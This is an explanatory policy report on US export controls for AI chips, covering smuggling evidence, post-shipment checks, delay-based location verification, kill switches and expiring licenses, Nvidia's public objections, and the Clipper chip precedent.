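# Resistance by Chip Vendors and Host States to US-Mandated Hardware Security Controls

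## Why the United States wants security controls on exported AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most of the chips in this dispute are graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia, an American company, designs for data centers, where operators link thousands of them to work as one machine. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful chips since October 2022, chiefly to keep them out of China. Some lawmakers and analysts also want to build part of the enforcement into the chips themselves. The milder proposals call for location verification, which checks whether a chip is where its export permission allows it to be. The harsher ones would add a kill switch, which would let someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely. Nvidia has publicly rejected kill switches, China's internet regulator has questioned the company about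 its chips, and governments that host large data centers have their own reasons to dislike equipment that a foreign power can check or disable.

The American case for the restrictions starts with military use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, gives the official reasoning in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19. BIS argues that a country with enough of these chips can train and run models that help it develop weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. There is some direct evidence of military demand. The data company WireScreen analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military procurement tenders and found 540 requests for specific chip models between 2019 and 2025, nearly half of them for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China.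 The records do not show whether the military received the chips, and the period begins three years before the controls did.

### How BIS attaches a condition

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items and can require a license to export them, re-export them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The United States therefore claims authority over a chip even after its sale. GAO noted in 2025 that the Defense, Energy and State departments also help review license applications.

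An export condition is something that a seller or buyer must do or accept in return for permission. BIS can attach one to a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, shows how this works for Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips going to China. BIS had started from a presumption that it would refuse such licenses. It now considers them case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that:

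- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received;
- exports will not delay orders from customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that unauthorized parties cannot use the chips over a network;
- an independent laboratory, headquartered in the United States and testing there, will confirm the chips' performance before they ship.

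Most of this happens on paper or before the chips leave the country, but customer screening has to continue for as long as the data center runs. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but in practice that means asking the buyer or sending someone to look.

BIS can also attach a condition to an exemption. Under the November rule, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports on the transaction. The exemption saves them the time it takes to get a license. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the current leadership of BIS, put the average processing time at 62 days in 2025, up from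 38 in 2023.

The same rule also covers who rents time on a chip, not only where the chip is located. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center supplying a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H200s. The requirement also applies when an operator takes on such customers later, even if it had no part in the original sale. BIS is claiming broad authority over machines in other countries, and it has few ways of finding out whether an operator is ignoring the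 rule.

### What BIS can see after shipment

The main instrument is the post-shipment verification, described in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). BIS analysts review shipping records, license files and intelligence reports to identify risky shipments. An export control officer then visits the end user to check whether the goods are there and being used as intended. An analyst rates the result as favorable, unfavorable or unverified. A result is unverified if the officer could not finish the check, for example because the end user would not cooperate or restricted access to the site.

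In fiscal year 2024, BIS made 174 such checks on about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or roughly one in 10,000. The auditors also found that 99 of the 642 verifications BIS selected over five years were still open in its tracking system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had stayed open for more than a year. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations.

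These figures cover all goods, and BIS may well check AI chips more often than the average export. But they also leave out an important route for chips, because a server that a dealer ships to Malaysia and then moves on to China counts as an export to Malaysia. Staffing limits how far BIS can cover such routes. Newsday reported in December 2024 that Commerce had only 11 export control officers worldwide to make these visits. BIS later asked Congress for money to hire 18 export control officers and almost 200 enforcement agents, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (2025).

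More officers would help only up to a point, if federal prosecutors in New York are right about servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company that builds them with Nvidia's chips. The prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to divert the servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), dated December 8. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that the scheme allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector can easily count servers, but checking that each one works and holds the right chips takes much more work, and the owner can still move them the following week.

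### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count of how many AI chips are smuggled into China. Prosecutions give the most detailed evidence, though much of it is still allegation. The largest is the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors first brought charges in March 2026, alleging that employees had steered $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. They allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. In October 2026 the FBI arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling over $300 million of servers using false paperwork and shipments through third countries (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). Smaller schemes seem to require little more than a phone. According to court records described in Fortune (2026), a New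 York marketing executive drafted a message seeking buyers, or a customer willing to act as a front, and within half an hour a partner told him to remove every mention of China.

Public records show a different and much smaller part of the traffic. A September study by C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, drew on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. According to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), such purchases are hard to spot because sellers include the chips in large orders that cover many products and vendors. The trade data showed another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, which went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China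 between 2023 and 2025.

Together that is about $15 million, a tiny sum compared with the Super Micro allegations. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and considers its findings almost certainly an understatement. It also reports that Megaspeed's total imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 were worth $4.6 billion. C4ADS traced the company's opaque ownership structure and found possible links to China, but did not show that the $4.6 billion of hardware went there.

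Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, made the most careful attempt to estimate the total in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia model from 2022 that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing in China. Epoch blended two estimates, one based on evidence about exports and the other on evidence about sales in China. For the first, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, discounted for allegations that might be false, and scaled the result up for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied reporters' counts of Chinese gray-market dealers by the likely sales of each and added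 an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

The agreement is encouraging, but the export-side estimate depends heavily on one guess. Epoch assumed, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted chips, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch's list of diversion cases, and Epoch treated them as separate. The December indictment alleges that some of the Super Micro servers were for Megaspeed, so the two entries may overlap. The Megaspeed entry was already uncertain because it is based on the gap between the 136,000 GPUs that the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites, and the missing chips may not all have gone to China.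 Epoch also thinks the flow may have slowed since 2025, because investigators broke up several large operations and Washington loosened some of the controls.

Even so, this evidence suggests that chip diversion is not trivial. Most of the alleged schemes also depended on the same weakness: once a server leaves the seller, BIS relies mainly on what the people holding it choose to report. A check that runs on the chip itself would be harder to fool with an empty replica and would not require an officer to travel to inspect it. For these reasons, sponsors of the Chip Security Act in Congress want to make location checks compulsory.

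### Who has to cooperate

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, gave the United States a general scheme for a few months for deciding which countries could buy AI chips and on what terms. It exempted eighteen close allies from its restrictions, capped imports for about 120 countries, and barred sales to adversaries such as China and Russia, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Nvidia opposed it. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) complained that the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", the risk-data company Kharon reported at the time. The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally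 rescinded it in November 2026. Older license requirements, including those for companies headquartered in China, continued to apply in the meantime, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). But no general scheme replaced the rule, and officials have set terms for other large buyers deal by deal, most visibly in the Gulf.

Bargaining gives vendors and buyers a say, and a hardware control needs more of their cooperation than a written rule does. The vendor has to build the control. Nvidia designs the chips and writes the low-level software that runs on them, so the US government cannot add a feature without Nvidia's engineers. As an American company, Nvidia is also the party that US law reaches most easily. The buyer has to run the control, which means leaving the software in place, keeping a network connection open for the check and letting the results go out. A buyer may be a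 large American cloud company with a great deal to lose from a violation, or a foreign startup with much less to lose.

The host state, meaning the country where the data center stands, can keep American officials out and could also forbid a local operator to send reports on its machines abroad. Under its October 2022 rules, BIS may tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent end-use checks, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The November 2026 rule goes further, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. These threats carry weight with a government that wants American chips, but less with one that has begun to see the chips themselves as a danger, as China's did when it questioned Nvidia over the H20, a model the company had designed to comply with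 US controls.

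## Kill switches, backdoors and location checks: what each can do

A location check estimates where a chip is, a kill switch stops it from working, and a backdoor gives someone hidden access to it. People arguing publicly about chip security often treat the three as one thing, although a buyer could reasonably accept a location check and refuse the other two. Five questions help separate them: who can trigger the control, what it can do to the chip, whether the owner can refuse it, whether the owner can see it working, and what happens when the chip is offline.

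A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely, whether or not the vendor discloses it. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses the owner's security, so a secret shutdown command would be both a backdoor and a kill switch. But a backdoor does not have to disable anything, and a spy would usually prefer the chip to keep running.

Location verification by itself shows where a chip is without affecting how it runs. Geofencing slows or stops a chip outside an approved area. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this "region locking" and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in one part of the world. An expiring license, which researchers usually call offline licensing, lets a chip do a fixed amount of work, then slows or stops it until someone supplies a new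 license.

| Control | Who can trigger it | What it can do to the chip | Can the owner refuse it? | Can the owner see it working? | What happens offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Anyone who knows about it, including a hacker who finds it | Depends on the design: copy data, change settings or stop the chip | No, because the owner does not know about it | No | Remote access fails until the chip reconnects |
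| Kill switch (remote command) | Whoever can sign the shutdown command | Stop or slow it | Only by blocking the command | The effect, but perhaps not the mechanism beforehand | The command cannot arrive, so the chip keeps working |
| Expiring license | The issuer, by withholding the next license | Stop or slow it once the allowance runs out | Not after installation | Yes, if the chip displays what is left | The chip works until the allowance runs out, unless someone delivers a new license by hand |
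| Location check | Whoever runs the servers, or the owner | Nothing | Yes, by blocking the traffic | Yes, if the vendor publishes the software | The location is unknown, but the chip keeps working |
| Geofence | The chip's own software, after a failed location test | Stop or slow it | Not after installation | Usually | Depends on whether the design counts silence as a failure |

These are the simplest versions of each control, and real designs can combine them. The ability to refuse a control is also a matter of degree. An operator can always block the traffic that a location check needs, but the vendor may then decline to sell it more chips.

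### How a location check uses delay

The IAPS report considered several ways of finding a chip. GPS can be accurate to a few meters, but the satellite signals may not reach into a data center, and a cheat can fake them with about $200 of equipment. Nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers also give a position, but they run on infrastructure that is easy to manipulate. IAPS preferred to measure delay, meaning the time a message takes to reach the chip and come back. The check needs a trusted "landmark" server in a known place, and it runs as follows:

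1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature came from that particular chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signature relies on attestation, a feature of current Nvidia chips that lets a chip prove its identity and the state of its software to a remote checker.

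The last step is to convert the response time into a maximum distance. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signals had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Suppose an exporter sells a chip to a data center in Abu Dhabi and a smuggler moves it to Shenzhen, about 6,000 km away. Over fiber, the challenge and the reply would each take at least 30 milliseconds, so a server in Abu Dhabi could not receive an answer in under about 60. A radio or satellite link carries signals at nearly the speed of light and could in principle cut that to about 40 milliseconds, which is still much too slow for the chip to appear to be in Abu Dhabi.

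The smuggler can make the chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer, because the reply cannot be sent any earlier. The chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it. An accomplice in Abu Dhabi cannot sign the number without the chip's key, and forwarding it to the chip in Shenzhen saves no time.

A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one may mean only that an honest operator's traffic took a roundabout route. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberate delay would leave a suspiciously large area of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which could itself prompt an investigation. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China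 (CNAS, 2025). Under this approach, an honest owner has a reason to answer quickly, and BIS has a reason to investigate those who do not.

Some designs have the chip measure its own distance from well-known servers by timing their responses. Scott Best of Rambus, a company that sells security technology for chips, explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that the operator of a private data center can impersonate those servers from the next room, so the chip wrongly calculates that it is close to the real ones. The chip therefore has to authenticate the servers, and it is simpler to have a trusted server do the timing instead.

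The verifier should also calculate distance using the physical speed limit, not the speed of ordinary internet traffic. IAPS warned that a smuggler could use "dark fiber", which is unused cable, to avoid congestion and detours on the public network. If the verifier assumes that signals travel at only 100 km per millisecond, it would interpret a 30-millisecond round trip as a distance of 1,500 km, when a smuggler with a private line could be 3,000 km away. Using the physical limit closes this loophole, but it also makes chips that haven't been smuggled look farther away than they are.

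The remedy is to put servers near the data centers. Every extra millisecond of signing or network routing adds 100 km to the chip's possible distance from the server. This hardly matters in Abu Dhabi, which is thousands of kilometers from China. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so timing alone could rule out China only if a chip there answered a local server in under two milliseconds. The forum post *AI Compute Governance* notes that placing trusted servers this densely might be prohibitive, especially in places prone to smuggling.

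### Accuracy, cost and value to BIS

IAPS expected delay-based checks to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the method and the network. *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, gives about 50 miles. The best accuracy reported is about 20 miles. To prove from signal speed alone that a chip is that close, a single server would have to complete the whole exchange in about a third of a millisecond. Such results presumably depend on a server very close by, or on statistical estimates from several servers, which a smuggler might be able to distort. Export enforcement rarely needs this much precision, because knowing the country is usually enough.

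The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It assessed physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation on whether each was accurate, secure and repeatable, and produced results regulators could verify. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks, which CSET calls ping-based, met all four criteria.

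CSET then compared the two on cost. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published in October, that the team had simulated more than 10 million scenarios. Ping-based checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. If the model is roughly right, this is a strong result because it does not depend on one favorable set of assumptions. But a simulation cannot show how quickly smugglers will learn to beat the system, and Feldgoise said that how much smuggling the system would deter was "unknowable".

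CSET described the cost of location verification as "feasible but non-trivial", a less optimistic view than earlier estimates. In 2024 IAPS thought that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That figure is now largely outdated, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still relied on it in April 2026. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The system might need fewer new servers, because a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers rented from Google. Either way, the hardware looks cheap next to the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case. The cost of following up alarms is harder to estimate.

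Investigating chips that stop responding could take considerable work. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States monitored a million exported chips and that one in a hundred stopped responding each month because of repairs, network changes or mistakes. BIS would receive 10,000 alarms a month. It could group them by data center and ignore most of them, but it would still need staff to work out which unresponsive chips had gone to China.

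CSET recommended that one body keep a record of where every chip is supposed to be, even as chips change hands, and that a third party certified by BIS run the servers so that vendors would not be checking up on their own customers. It also suggested letting companies try different methods before BIS settled on any of them. CSET thought location checks would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but warned that they had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

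Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, are more positive about delay-based checks, which they rate as highly effective and not invasive. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective too, but invasive. They would use the delay check first, and send inspectors or ask for a video tour if something looked wrong. They think companies could set up such a system in about a year. The technology already exists in some form. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, citing Reuters, described an optional Nvidia service that estimates location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers.

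### What a location check can miss

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that a delay check reveals little while a chip is in a shipping crate or a warehouse, and smugglers can use that time. The replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case could not have signed a challenge, so a system that required a response from each chip would probably have exposed the substitution. But the real servers might have been in China for weeks before anyone noticed that their chips had not responded.

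A smuggler could also defeat a location check by extracting the secret key from a chip in Shenzhen and loading it into a small device in Abu Dhabi, which would then answer every challenge on time. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia stores the key on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Removing it would require highly specialized tools. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, responds to this threat by proposing to identify chips by physical quirks of the hardware instead. The method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Even if extraction is possible, a smuggler would have to repeat it for every chip that has its own key, which may be the best protection against its use on a shipment of thousands.

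A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location is meaningful only in context. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia, and every chip there would pass a location check. BIS's November rule addresses this problem through licenses and customer screening, which more accurate timing in location checks cannot replace.

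### Remote disabling and expiring licenses

With a location check, people decide what to do about a missing chip. Some researchers have proposed letting the chip enforce the rule itself, most simply through a remote shutdown command. The vendor or regulator would sign the command with a secret key, and the chip would stop working after confirming the signature.

A remote command would be a poor way to stop smuggling because it has to reach the chip, and a smuggler has every reason to block it. It would more easily reach a law-abiding operator who leaves the vendor's management software connected. A government that buys chips legally may therefore have more to fear from such a command than smugglers do.

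An expiring license avoids the connection problem by making shutdown the default. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licenses as temporary passwords that each unlock a set number of operations. Once the chip has performed them, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another license. An H100 can perform very roughly a thousand trillion operations per second, so a license for 2.6 billion trillion operations would last about a month at full speed, or two months if the chip were idle half the time.

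"Offline" means that the chip does not need a network connection. Under the scheme in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the issuer could deliver a license digitally or on physical media, so someone could carry it into a data center that has no outside link. The paper calls the mechanism a "controllable pause button" because the issuer could halt AI development after the hardware was in use. The issuer would do this by no longer issuing licenses, without having to send a shutdown command, so the owner could not prevent the halt by disconnecting the chips.

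A data center that has to renew its licenses every week could lose the use of its chips within days if the issuer refuses. One that holds a year's worth of licenses has time to negotiate or buy other equipment, but a smuggler who steals its chips and licenses could also use them for a year. It is therefore hard to see how licensing could be a strong tool against smuggling while imposing only mildly on legitimate buyers.

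Expiring licenses may not require new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described a minimal version that a vendor could deliver as an update to firmware, the chip's low-level software. The chip would have to reject firmware that lacks a valid signature, prevent the owner from going back to an earlier version, and keep a secure record of which licenses it had already used. These security features are fairly common, and the paper estimated that existing chips with them could support the scheme within a year. Attackers might still defeat it, but they could need expensive equipment and might struggle to repeat the attack on thousands of chips.

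Not all supporters of location checks want chips that can be shut down remotely. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", but that the ability to shut chips down remotely could create new vulnerabilities. Whoever controlled the shutdown might use it unilaterally, even when the location data were inconsistent. Outsiders might also gain access to it, and a vendor cannot remove that risk by promising restraint.

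### When a check becomes a kill switch

Whether a control is a check or a kill switch depends on what follows a failed check. If the result goes to an investigator, who can visit the site or block future sales, the control is still a check. It becomes a kill switch if a failed check, or a decision by the party running it, stops chips that the buyer already owns, even without an explicit shutdown command.

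Suppose a vendor withholds software updates from any chip that fails a location check. The chip keeps working, so this is not yet a kill switch. But the vendor can penalize the owner remotely, and the penalty grows as security flaws go unrepaired and newer AI software stops supporting the chip's outdated software. A bank or defense ministry may soon find it unacceptable to run unpatched machines. If the firmware also has an expiry date, the arrangement amounts to an expiring license, because refusing the check eventually stops the chip. An owner who could get security fixes separately would be in a much stronger position.

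A remote wipe under the user's control may be harmless, although it looks more alarming. AI Frontiers mentions that owners can remotely disable stolen iPhones, and an operator might want something similar for a stolen server. A mechanism that only the owner can use is by definition not a kill switch. But if the wipe command passes through the vendor's servers, the buyer needs to know whether the vendor could issue one itself, perhaps under a court order. If it could, the wipe is also a kill switch for the vendor. Rented data centers complicate this further, because the company whose work is running on a chip usually does not own it.

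The third case is an expiring license that the buyer accepted in the contract. The buyer might have good reasons to accept it, since the 2024 firmware paper suggests that such licenses could permit sales that export restrictions would otherwise prohibit. The buyer's consent means that the license is not a backdoor, and it may make the bargain fair. The license is still a kill switch, because someone other than the owner can disable the chips remotely by withholding the next license. The host state may not have agreed to anything, although its hospitals or ministries could come to depend on the machines.

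These cases help explain why some buyers distrust even a plain location check. The IAPS report said that its mechanisms would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", and the system it described fits that assurance. But the report also listed region locking and remote lockdown among the things regulators might later do with location data. A vendor could in principle add either a location check or a minimal expiring license through a firmware update, so a buyer who accepts an update for the location check is also relying on the vendor not to send one that adds the license.

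That power comes from the vendor's control over which software its chips will accept, not from the location check. An owner can keep some protection by inspecting updates before installing them and declining those it does not like. A rule that ties updates to a location check therefore deserves more suspicion than the check alone.

The Chip Security Act includes a clause meant to reassure buyers about kill switches. CAIS Action Fund says that the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the text it quotes says only that nobody may construe the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause does not stop a vendor from building a kill switch or a later law from requiring one.

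## Nvidia's argument against mandated controls

Nvidia's main public argument against built-in controls is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post of August 5, 2025, by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr. Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over suspected backdoors in the H20, as Fortune (2025) reported, and members of the US Congress wanted location checks on exported chips.

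Representative Bill Foster wanted to go beyond location checks. He proposed tracking AI chips and stopping diverted ones from booting, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) noted that the Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks, also called for an assessment of ways to stop unauthorized use. Reber was therefore responding to a real proposal, although the Act does not require a kill switch.

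His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A built-in control is a single point of failure.
2. Attackers will find it, which makes it "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".
3. The owner cannot remove a flaw in hardware, so the danger lasts as long as the chip does.
4. The existence of such controls would destroy trust in US technology.
5. Therefore nobody should build them.

Reber writes that hard-coded, single-point controls are "always a bad idea". He compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He distinguishes such controls from optional software that the user controls, such as the feature that finds or wipes a lost phone. Nvidia is happy to offer tools of that kind for monitoring and repair.

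The post begins by listing uses of Nvidia's GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Most proposals concern only the data-center chips that the United States already restricts, although Tom's Hardware reported that the Chip Security Act would also cover some high-end consumer GPUs.

### One key for every chip

A component is a single point of failure if its failure stops the whole system or makes it insecure. A remote shutdown command fits this description well. If one cryptographic key can authorize the command for every chip, anyone who copies the key can stop all of them, and so can a dishonest employee or a court with power over the company that holds it.

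However, Nvidia already holds keys of this sort. Its chips check that new firmware carries the company's signature, so a thief with the signing key could in principle disable a chip with firmware passed off as an update. Customers who want proof that their chips are genuine also rely on Nvidia. Fleet Intelligence, its GPU monitoring service, confirms the chips' integrity through Nvidia's own attestation service and the firmware reference values it publishes. If it were always wrong to depend on one company's keys, Nvidia could not safely deliver the "timely patching" that Reber recommends.

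A kill switch would still add to the existing risk from stolen keys, most of all if a single key could do harm quickly and everywhere. A thief with the firmware key has to write working malicious firmware, reach the machines and install it, and a careful operator tests updates on a few machines first. With a shutdown key, the thief only has to deliver a short signed message.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes a design meant to avoid a single point of failure. Each chip would contain thousands of independent "security blocks", and an attacker would have to get past every one without damaging the chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie concedes that firmware versions of the idea, including one he proposed earlier, could have single points of failure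 that a sophisticated physical attack might exploit.

But the blocks protect against someone unlocking a chip, while Reber worries about outsiders locking one. If all the blocks accept the same key, anyone who steals or misuses it can halt the chip, whether it has one block or 10,000. Requiring signatures from two independent parties would better address this objection.

### What an attacker could do with it

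Reber writes that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. That is hard to dispute, but the main proposals are not secret. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its keys. A smuggler who knows how a delay-based location check works still cannot send a signal faster than light. The main danger with a published control is that someone steals a key or exploits a mistake in the design.

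*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check one another's compliance with AI rules, adds to Reber's evidence for that danger. It finds that on-chip verification faces "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". It also reports that most high-performance chips appear to come from design processes that neglect important precautions, such as inviting leading outside experts to attack the product.

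This supports Reber's case, but it is also awkward for Nvidia because vendors decide how much outside testing to allow. The post recommends "independent validation" as part of good security. If Nvidia allowed enough of it, the company's argument that its chips cannot safely include a control would be weaker.

Who benefits from a successful attack also matters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) identifies theft of a chip's private key as the main security problem for on-chip location checks. A smuggler who stole the key would escape detection, but an honest buyer's data center would be no less safe.

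An attack on a kill switch could shut down machines in use. A hostile government could launch one in a crisis, and the victims might well be American. If Nvidia built one version of each chip for all its customers, a switch that Congress intended for exports would also be in data centers in Virginia and Texas. Reber mentions critical infrastructure only in general terms, but the risk to it is probably his best argument.

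### Whether the owner can remove it

Reber calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". How permanent a flaw is depends on where the control sits. An owner can uninstall software that runs on the server. The vendor can repair firmware, but the owner usually cannot replace it with anything the vendor has not signed. Neither can change a flaw in the circuits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that correcting flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

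One of Reber's own examples suggests that hardware flaws can sometimes be contained after chips are in use. He praises the response to Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in ordinary processors that could let one program read another's secrets. Vendors largely contained them by updating software and firmware on existing machines, though the updates reduced performance somewhat. A flaw in circuits designed to resist tampering would presumably be harder to work around.

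Smugglers will remove any control that is easy to remove, so a regulator who wants a control to work against them must also prevent honest owners from removing it. Neither side can engineer away this trade-off, and it means that Reber's objection applies most strongly to the designs that work best against theft. A location check partly avoids the problem because the chip stops responding if someone removes the check, which reveals the removal and lets someone look for the chip.

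### The Clipper chip

Reber's main historical precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in April 1993. The chip encrypted phone calls and other communications, but let the government decrypt them through "key escrow", in which federal agencies kept copies of the keys. Export controls were part of the plan. At the time, the United States classified encryption equipment as a munition, and companies needed a State Department license to sell it abroad. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that these rules were meant to pressure companies, while Clipper offered them an incentive: strong encryption they could freely export, provided the government could decrypt the communications.

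Matt Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. His technical account, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), explains how the system worked:

1. Two devices agreed on a session key, a fresh secret for encrypting one conversation.
2. The sender's chip produced a 128-bit "Law Enforcement Access Field". This held the chip's 32-bit serial number, an encrypted copy of the 80-bit session key and a 16-bit checksum, all encrypted again with a "family key" common to every chip.
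3. The receiver's chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a field with a valid checksum.
4. A wiretapper who had recorded the conversation opened the field with the family key, read the serial number and took it to two federal agencies, each of which held half of that chip's individual key.
5. The wiretapper combined the halves, recovered the session key and decrypted the conversation.

Blaze asked whether a user could send a false field. The receiving chip did not have the sender's individual key, so it could not verify the encrypted session key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could try random strings on their own chip until one passed, then send it. The receiving device would decrypt the conversation as usual, but a wiretapper who opened the field would find only random bits.

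Each attempt took 38 milliseconds on a prototype card that the National Security Agency (NSA) had given Blaze, so the search would take about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for a phone call but tolerable for email or stored files. Sixty cards in parallel could finish in under 45 seconds.

The flaw let users evade government access but did not let anyone else listen in. Blaze wrote that his methods arguably made users safer by removing the access field as a source of attack. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which the federal standards agency issued in June 1994, made the same point in the chip's defense. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without escrow. This was a reasonable answer to Blaze, but it also gave good reason to doubt that the program would catch many criminals.

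Reber writes more loosely that the flaws could have let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, and that the system created central weaknesses adversaries could exploit. The second claim has some basis, because the government's growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target. But Blaze describes this as a danger, not as something that happened.

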